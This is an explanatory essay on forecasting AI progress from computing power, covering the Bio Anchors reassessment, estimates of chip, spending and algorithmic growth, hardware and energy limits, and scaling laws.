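He compared forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's power use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that people find the computation comparison more convincing only because they know less about it. He added that the errors wouldn't cancel out. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computation, so estimates based on the only method known today will usually be too high.

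The brain shows that a certain amount of processing can be enough for human-level intelligence. An estimate of that amount rules out the claim that human-level AI needs a physically impossible computer. But the estimate isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because that depends on when people find a method that needs as little processing as the brain does.

### Which inputs were wrong

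In February 2026, Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reassessed the forecast. Alexander took most of his numbers from a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but ignored that companies would also train each model for longer. Their big mistake was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the measured figure was about 200%.

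Over ten years, 30% a year makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient, while 200% a year makes them about 59,000 times as efficient. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of programs that label photographs, in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019. It halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that nobody has built, as they can for a photograph contest. Alexander cites later research in which progress was much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had written in her report that she spent the least time on the part about algorithmic progress.

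The biology that gave the report its name, and drew much of the criticism, affected the forecast date less than a growth rate taken from photograph labelling. According to Alexander, the model required effective compute to increase by a factor of about 10¹² and used a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, while the real figure was 10.7. Starting from 2020, that increase takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7. (Cotra's own date was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years.) A thousandfold error about the brain moves the date by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

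When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of around 2030. Alexander remarks that this matches current opinion, but that is a weak test because current opinion partly comes from the same trends. Events so far have tested the model's inputs, but they can't test its estimate of the compute required until somebody builds such a system or exceeds that amount without producing one.

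Alexander credits some of the early critics. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that the model, though complicated, depended on one or two numbers, and pointed to the thin evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra entered key quantities as single values instead of ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was. Her model gave a less than 10% chance to a date as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely.

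Alexander is less generous to Yudkowsky, who had expected a new approach to make the whole calculation obsolete. Alexander thinks none has appeared, although he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect a date before 2050. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers, which uses computing power when people use the model as well as in training. A LessWrong user replied to Alexander that this was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander had mentioned it, but considered it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

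Another reader suspected that Cotra's date came from social pressure to sound reasonable, and that with a better figure for algorithms she would have adjusted something else. Alexander answered that she had little choice, because Hernandez and Brown had done the only suitable study. The reader replied that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040, had changed several other inputs, so she clearly had room to adjust. The update shows that she could have reached a different date, but it doesn't show why she chose the one she did.

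The most damaging reply, a checkable version of Yudkowsky's objection, came from David Schneider-Joseph in a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that human designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times, worse than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of an Nvidia chip. Schneider-Joseph noticed that most of these have nothing to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet the model assumes that algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, which makes them about 190 times more efficient in twenty years. Cotra's method for measuring the gap would therefore have missed nearly all of the progress that the rest of the model depends on.

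### The same comparison, used against near-term AI

Comparing chips with brains can also support late dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the comparison to argue for a very late date. Ari Allyn-Feuer works on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, who has a doctorate in applied physics, worked at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

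The contest set a high bar, nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less, which the authors took to include physical work by robots. They named ten things that must all go right, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4%. The lowest number, 0.16, is the chance that running an AI in place of one worker costs less than $25 an hour. They put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and thought an AI might need up to 10,000 times more or less than that. They also estimated that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and would gain at most two within 15 years.

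Most of that depends on the figure for the brain. Suppose a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rents for $2.50 an hour. The hardware to match one brain then costs:

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour now | After a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $0.25 | $0.0025 |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10¹⁵ | $2.50 | $0.025 |
| Carlsmith, top of range | 10¹⁷ | $250 | $2.50 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | $250,000 | $2,500 |
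| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | $2.5 million | $25,000 |

Even the lower of their two figures, 10²⁰ operations per second, is a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the physical limit on computation. If each operation erases at least one bit, a brain doing 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second would be within a factor of 7 to 70 of that limit, even though nerve cells spend much of their energy pumping ions back and forth. The estimate makes more sense as the amount of computation needed to simulate the brain's chemistry in detail, which an AI doesn't have to do to perform a person's job.

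Their forecast for hardware has held up better. They predicted a hundredfold gain in 15 years, which is 36% a year, and AI hardware has recently become about 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year. The low end of that range matches their forecast, while the high end would produce a thousandfold gain over the same period. More efficient algorithms reduce the cost further.

They gave a 46% chance that the world could produce enough chips and electricity, an estimate that also depends on how much computation is needed to match the brain. They expected manufacturing to be easy if AI needed around 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Production can expand quickly, as Broadcom's shipments did when they grew by about 65% in a single quarter of 2026. But if replacing one worker takes 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, those 800,000 chips would replace between two and twenty people,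 compared with two million at Carlsmith's middle estimate.

Correcting the hardware estimates does not by itself make an early date likely, however. If the steps on running costs and chip production were both certain to succeed, the 0.4% would rise to 5.4%. Limiting the question to intellectual work also removes the step on robots, which raises the figure to 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, though they defend their steps as necessary. The remaining doubt comes from possible wars, regulation and other disruptions, and from whether researchers will find the right algorithms (60%) and whether AI can learn faster than people do (40%). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote "hard to say" for both of these software steps, and no estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would have helped them judge either one.

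## Where AI's computing power comes from and what could limit it

Ajeya Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, which rises when a dollar buys more arithmetic, when developers spend more, and when better methods need less arithmetic for the same result. If AI progress came mainly from faster chips, cheaper arithmetic would account for most of this growth.

### Chips, money and algorithms

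Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, estimate how fast each factor has grown over the last decade. Chips give about 1.5 times more computing power per dollar each year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together that makes

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10 times a year to be cautious.

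Because the factors multiply, a fair comparison counts doublings. An 11.25-fold increase is about 3.5 doublings, of which algorithms supply 1.6, investment 1.3 and better chips only 0.6. As a share of the rounded total, chips account for

ln 1.5 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.18

or 18% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If chips had not improved at all and the other two factors had grown as before, effective compute would still have risen 7.5-fold a year.

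Other data change this share only slightly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these two rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, which implies that spending on them grows about 1.7-fold a year.

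| What the figures describe | Chips | Spending | Algorithms | Total per year | Chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware investment over the last decade | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 17% |
| Largest training runs | 1.49 | 3.5 | 3 | 16 | 15% |
| Largest training runs, faster algorithms | 1.49 | 3.5 | 6 | 31 | 12% |
| All AI chips sold | 1.49 | 1.7 | 3 | 7.5 | 20% |

So chips contribute between an eighth and a fifth, but we can infer little about cause from that share. Companies may have spent so much only because each dollar bought more computing than it had the year before.

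The table also shows the largest training runs growing much faster than chip sales. Developers have managed this partly by training for longer and partly by using a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a training run grows fivefold a year and its length stays the same, its share of that total rises by about half each year. A run that started at 1% would need every AI chip in the world after eleven years. Epoch AI finds that the top developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power today, so their share can still grow, but only temporarily.

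### How researchers measure better algorithms

Nobody can read algorithmic efficiency off a specification sheet. Researchers compare two methods at the same level of performance:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

If an old method took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and a new one takes 10²³, the efficiency gain is tenfold. One can also hold compute fixed, measure how much the results improve, and convert that improvement into the extra compute the old method would have needed to match it.

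The estimate of about threefold a year rests largely on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 103 transformers (the design behind today's language models) and 127 older networks. The study fits a formula that uses a model's number of parameters, the amount of training data and the year to predict the model's error at guessing the next word. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The transformer itself accounts for an estimated sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

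Genewein and colleagues also cite image recognition as evidence for a threefold gain per year. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the gain Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition works out to only 1.7-fold per year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures performance differently, combining the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score. It then looks for models that reach an earlier model's score with less training compute than any model before them. By this method, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 6 a year. In a rough analysis on LessWrong in December 2025, Aaron Scher estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year, based on how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones.

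The difference between 3 and 6 may look small, but over ten years it adds up to a factor of about a thousand.

The estimates vary partly because benchmark scores reflect improvements that don't show up in the error on ordinary text. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that training models to reason before they answer was by itself worth a tenfold increase in training compute. Later models can also learn from the answers of larger ones, so they take less compute to train, but the calculation usually leaves out the compute used for the larger model. A 60-fold yearly drop in the compute needed to match existing models therefore doesn't mean that the best models improve as much as they would with 60 times the compute.

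The lower estimates may still be too high. Developers with the most computing power also tend to use the best methods, so researchers fitting a statistical model can mistakenly attribute gains from scale to better algorithms. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that correcting for this could cut the measured total gain from algorithms about tenfold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

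Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains, which the 2024 study had put at about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate savings implied a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network commonly used for language before the transformer, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. Adding generous estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

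They found most of it by training both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. This happens when the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. If the transformer's error falls as a power β of its compute, T, and the LSTM's as a smaller power α, then

efficiency gain ∝ T^(β/α − 1)

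If β is 25% larger than α, a 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage ten times as large without any new inventions.

Extending these curves to about 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023 (the largest used far more), gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data, which researchers worked out in 2022. The gain averages 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, compared with 2.5-fold for the earlier total of 22,000-fold.

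This is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the budget that the curves have to reach. A small error in either slope would change the result considerably. The experiments also leave out everything after 2023, including the training that teaches models to reason. Genewein and colleagues, citing other work, attribute most of the gains to many small improvements that add up. That is hard to reconcile with these results, which are better evidence on this point because the experiments tested the small improvements together, and much of their separate value disappeared.

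The measured efficiency gain also depends on the reference model. The latest transformers in the analysis seem to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with a plain transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. A forecaster who extends the 63% assumes that more compute will keep increasing the transformer's lead over the LSTM, a design that few people still use.

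Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient for someone training small models. Moore's law gives a 32-fold increase in ten years. So chips' small share of growth is typical of developers with very large budgets, and a university laboratory may have gained more from better hardware than from better algorithms.

Algorithms also depend on computing power because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model around this. They assume that ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and that the main bottleneck in finding them is computing power for experiments. In the long run the model gives

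growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = k × growth rate of experimental compute

where k is a constant. If the growth of compute halves, progress in algorithms halves with it.

They apply this to the time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of the longest task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If OpenAI's spending follows the company's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, a system that completes month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

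As a check, the researchers compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. More training compute lengthened the time horizon at roughly the same rate in both, as their forecasting model requires, with some levelling off among the largest. The researchers don't consider this comparison decisive, and it tests only the link between compute and time horizon. The forecast's assumption about research is more doubtful. It rules out AI systems doing so much of the research themselves that algorithms improve quickly without more chips, and anyone who expects that will reject the forecast.

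### Have chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that the growth is about to end for physical reasons. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic, but they improve data movement much less, because moving data farther across a chip takes more time and energy. A processor's small memory near the arithmetic units is much faster than its larger, more distant memories, though all use the same technology. Designers could fit far more arithmetic units on a chip than its memory could supply with data.

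In his account, graphics processors reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then they have improved through features that engineers can add only once, such as circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit number formats. His research on short formats led him to think that going below 4 bits brings only trade-offs. Connecting chips more efficiently within a rack would still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

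He combines this with a rule that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. He argues that improving chips used to supply that growth, so developers got steady progress at a steadily rising cost, but that the cost must now grow exponentially. "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", he wrote.

Dettmers thinks AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that software agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that an AI model working from his dictation had written over 95% of the words in his essay. His definition of artificial general intelligence also includes physical work, so his doubts about robots don't count against AI that can do intellectual work.

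Dan Fu replied a week later. He is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing power for AI and so benefits if customers think there is more to gain from it. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of their chips' capacity, and that running a finished model often used less than 10%. He also says that developers had barely begun to train with 4-bit numbers, and that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, before the newest clusters of over 100,000 chips came into use.

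The 20% figure partly supports Dettmers, because chips waiting for data are one reason so much capacity goes unused. He and Fu disagree about how much of the waste better software can remove. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said AI agents could already help write kernels, the low-level programs that control how a GPU does its work. If so, AI may help recover some of the idle capacity.

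Even if Fu is entirely right, the unused capacity is limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% would increase training speed by a factor of 2.5, and raising it to 100% would increase it by a factor of five. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training might double the speed again. Together, these gains would be at most tenfold, or one year of growth at the recent rate, so they can delay a slowdown but can't sustain that growth.

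### What happened to hardware and models in 2026

Dettmers's claim about 2018 doesn't fit the price data. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Shorter number formats can't explain the whole trend, because Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits per number therefore shows no improvement.

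Performance per dollar improved in jumps, much as Dettmers would expect. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation.

Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also comes to 49% a year. But that comparison starts before his supposed peak. Compared with the A100 of 2020, the gain is about 3.6-fold in five years, or 29% a year. Whole systems improved at a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, by 2025 leading AI supercomputers had been doubling their performance every nine months and their purchase price every 13 months, which means performance per dollar rose about 33% a year. So chips kept improving after 2018, though perhaps by less than the usual factor of 1.5 a year.

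Dettmers could answer that all these figures use peak speeds, which he thinks memory can't support. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power available for AI agents, which call a model many times to complete a task, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' peak 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. If slow memory had made the new chips' extra speed useless, practical capacity should have grown more slowly than peak speed. Instead it grew faster, which supports Fu on running models, though training could be different.

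The gains he hopes for from 4-bit training may take longer. In its own tests, NVIDIA found that its latest Blackwell chips multiply blocks of numbers seven times as fast as the previous generation. But the new chips used 4-bit numbers and the older ones used wider numbers, because the older chips have no built-in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI found that new number formats have taken three or four years to come into wide use. The first Blackwell chips came out in 2024, so 4-bit training may not be common before 2027 or 2028.

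The clusters that Fu was waiting for now exist. The largest AI data centre in September 2024 had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2, the largest in November 2026, has the computing power of 1.5 million. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the next doubling will take at least 11 months.

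Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau. A year later, the Epoch AI index, which combines benchmark results, shows no sign of one. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with 166. But the new clusters haven't produced a visible jump above that trend. Dettmers allowed one or two years, and the second runs until the end of 2027, so the results so far disprove only the one-year version of his forecast.

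A larger problem with his argument is that the cost of the largest training runs grew 3.5-fold a year even while chips were improving. He says that better hardware used to spare developers exponentially growing costs, but it only reduced those costs somewhat. If chips stopped improving, scaling could continue for as long as somebody was willing to pay for it.

### Money, electricity and memory

Growth in spending on AI chips is already slowing. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending therefore grew 3.1-fold in 2024 but only 1.6-fold in 2025. In 2025, however, the average dollar bought 91% more performance than the year before, so better chips contributed more to the growth in computing power than extra spending did. If algorithms improved threefold that year, better chips would account for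 about 29% of the growth in effective compute. The usual share of under a fifth is an average over years when budgets grew very quickly, and it rises when spending growth slows.

Chip spending couldn't have kept growing at its earlier pace for long anyway. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise from $196 billion in 2025 to about $3.1 trillion in 2028, roughly a tenth of annual US economic output. At 1.6-fold a year, it would reach about $800 billion.

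Capital spending by the biggest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, so continued growth depends on lenders and shareholders believing that the spending will pay off.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for the text that models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been increasing its spending on computing fourfold a year. Strong demand brings in money for more chips, but serving customers also takes up existing chips that could be used for training.

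AI already uses tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state. Newer chips do more work per watt, so electricity use grows more slowly than computing power. If it started at 30 gigawatts and doubled every year, electricity use would reach 480 gigawatts after four years, about the average consumption of the United States. Power stations and transmission lines can't expand at that rate for long. A data centre that uses a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so many of the largest sites for 2028 are already under construction or in planning. Growth is therefore unlikely to stop suddenly before then unless companies abandon projects they have begun to pay for.

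Each AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. In October 2025 SK Hynix said that customers had already claimed everything it could produce in 2026. New memory factories take years to build, so a shortage could limit chip production even when buyers have the money and the electricity. Dettmers also thinks memory will improve less than any other part of the machine, which makes his argument stronger as a point about supply than about the physics of computation.

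The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The slower growth in chip spending also suggests a slowdown, as do OpenAI's projections, although those put it about a year later. Sales of new computing power may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence isn't statistically significant and might only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which has just begun to ship. Ord's forecast is plausible, but it covers 2027 onward, so events in 2026 couldn't have tested it.

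### If investment stops growing

If companies kept buying chips but stopped increasing their budgets, the factor of 2.5 would become 1, and better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year. Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for the cost of running a fixed AI task and conservatively estimate an improvement of fourfold or more.

This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if compute grew more slowly, which Whitfill and colleagues dispute. In their model, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute. Compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold, which is 31% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms would then improve 3^0.31 = 1.4-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and the combined gain would be only 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1-fold a year.

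| Assumption | Chips | Investment | Algorithms | Total per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11.25 | 2.9 |
| Chips stop improving | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Investment stops growing | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Investment stops growing and algorithms slow with it | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 9.3 |

If chips stopped improving and the other factors stayed the same, a thousandfold increase would take about six months longer. If investment stopped growing instead, it would take almost two years longer, or more than six years longer if algorithms depend on compute as strongly as Whitfill and colleagues assume. A forecast for the 2030s therefore depends much more on company budgets, and on that assumption, than on Moore's law.

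Under the fourfold assumption, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have recently fallen faster than that, partly because of competition. Work that only the richest companies can now afford to give an AI system would become cheap for almost anyone. But the calculation covers only tasks that AI can already do at some price. It gives no reason to think that ten years of falling costs would let the same system do a task that it cannot do at any price today.

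## How more computing power turns into better performance

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) disputes the idea that faster chips lead to intelligence. He adapts an argument from Vernor Vinge that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them. Even so, he thought in 2016 that superhuman AI would arrive in 30 or 40 years, and he accepted that faster computers had already helped by letting programs learn from more data in less time.

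This concession weakens the comparison. A faster dog has the same brain, but developers who use more computing power for training get a different network, usually one with more parameters that has learned from more text. Walsh is right about running a finished program faster. Whether his argument also covers training depends on how much a network improves when its training compute doubles, which researchers have measured.

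### Blind search and guided search

Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer, expects more computing power to improve performance very little. In Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*, he imagines a computer that takes a year to search every combination of 100,000 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast could handle only 100,001 bits in a year, and after forty doublings of speed, only 100,040. Adding computers helps no more than making one computer faster.

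Marks is right about the limits of blind search, and even overestimates what it can do. In a year, a real machine that tests 10¹⁸ combinations a second can try every combination of about 84 bits. But Marks says his argument also applies to training neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits, so a blind search for good values would never finish, yet a single fast chip can train such a network in about 33 hours.

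Training is much faster than blind guessing because it gets feedback. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10 billion combinations. Someone who can only pull the handle may have to try them all, and doubling the number of tries wouldn't cover even one more dial. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a hundred tries are enough, and two hundred will open a lock with twenty dials. Training is more like the lock that clicks, since the program calculates which way to adjust every parameter after each batch of predictions. It also needs only a good combination, not the single best one.

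With twice the compute, developers can train a network with about 1.4 times as many parameters on about 1.4 times as much text. If the original network has a billion 16-bit parameters, the larger one has about 6.6 billion more bits, whereas Marks's argument allows for only one more bit.

His argument still holds where there is no feedback. Someone guessing an encryption key learns nothing from a near miss, so doubling the computing power only lets them search for a key one bit longer.

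Speed helps only if the program suits the problem. A companion article, Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast*, gives the example of a supercomputer that tries only negative numbers and so never solves x + 2 = 5, while a pocket calculator counting up from 0 solves it on the fourth try. The article credits the programmer with the fit between program and problem, but in neural networks much of that fit comes from training, which itself uses computing power.

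The article also argues that computers can't reach human-level intelligence because driving, understanding language and many other tasks run into the halting problem. The problem is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop, and there is a proof that no program can do this for every possible program. The proof rules out a method that is right in every case, but people can drive, and nobody has shown that they have such a method either.

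### Chess and Go

Chess programs do search, so they are a better test of Marks's argument. A typical position allows about 35 moves, each of which allows about 35 replies, so the number of positions grows exponentially as a program looks further ahead. A program can reduce this growth to a factor of five or six per half-move (one player's turn) by skipping lines that can't affect its choice of move. At a factor of 5.5, doubling the computing power lets it look about 0.4 half-moves further ahead.

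Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, on which the difference between two players predicts their results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's lead in points, and a draw counts as half a win. According to a blog post by CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The post includes a graph of computer chess ratings, which rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while hardware improved exponentially.

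In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling. A player with a 73-point lead has an expected score of 60%.

The gains look linear partly because Elo points measure odds on a logarithmic scale. A 242-point gain multiplies the odds against a given opponent by about four. Walsh makes a similar point about intelligence in general, that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A sceptic could therefore describe the same chess results as diminishing returns and an enthusiast as exponential progress.

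Chess programs have become far stronger than the best human players. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record with a rating of 2,882, and the strongest programs have ratings above 3,500. The gap is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. If the gap were 600 rating points, the human could expect to score about 3 out of 100 in a 100-game match.

Better algorithms account for about half of the rating gain over eight years of Stockfish, a leading chess program, according to the LessWrong post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. An older program gained only 274 points from 200 times as much computing power, or about 36 per doubling. The gain per doubling will probably keep shrinking for the strongest programs, because chess is most likely a draw with perfect play, so no amount of computing power could beat a perfect defence.

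Go was harder for programs that relied on search, because a typical position allows about 250 moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On its own scale, DeepMind rated AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, 1,446 points higher than the version that beat Lee.

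AlphaZero, which applied the same approach to chess, examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It had learned which moves to examine, but it did much more arithmetic per position, so it didn't necessarily use less computing power.

A program with a superhuman rating can still have weaknesses that a person can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. He encircled its stones in a way that another program had discovered while looking for such weaknesses.

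### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso also found that exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear improvement in weather forecasting, predicting how proteins fold and oil exploration. They attribute between 49% and 94% of the progress in the five fields they studied to computing power.

Weather forecasting shows how more computing power can improve performance. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each box changes from one moment to the next. Halving the boxes' width in all three dimensions gives eight times as many boxes. The program usually has to halve its time steps as well, so each halving of the width multiplies the computation by about 16.

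This fits Dettmers's rule that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. If computing power grows more slowly, performance also improves more slowly, unless better methods make up for it.

### Scaling laws

For language models, a scaling law is a formula that relates prediction error to model size, data or training compute. Researchers calculate the error by averaging −ln p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 5% has an error of 3.0, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

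Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that

error ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 = 0.89. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If effective compute keeps growing roughly tenfold a year, as it has recently, that would take six years.

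An 11% cut in the error is a larger improvement than it seems, because the error is measured on a logarithmic scale. If the error starts at 3.0, an 11% cut reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of 20 equally likely tokens to about 14.5. Halving the error reduces it to 4.5.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a network's shape hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the error by only about 3%. They saw no sign of the trend ending. In their formula, the error falls towards zero, but they knew that it would have to level off first, because even a perfect predictor can't tell whether the next word in a letter will be "Tuesday" or "Wednesday".

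Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor to the formula after training more than 400 models:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain if model size and training text were unlimited. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

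Hoffmann and colleagues also found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Given ten times as much computing power, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for every model, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

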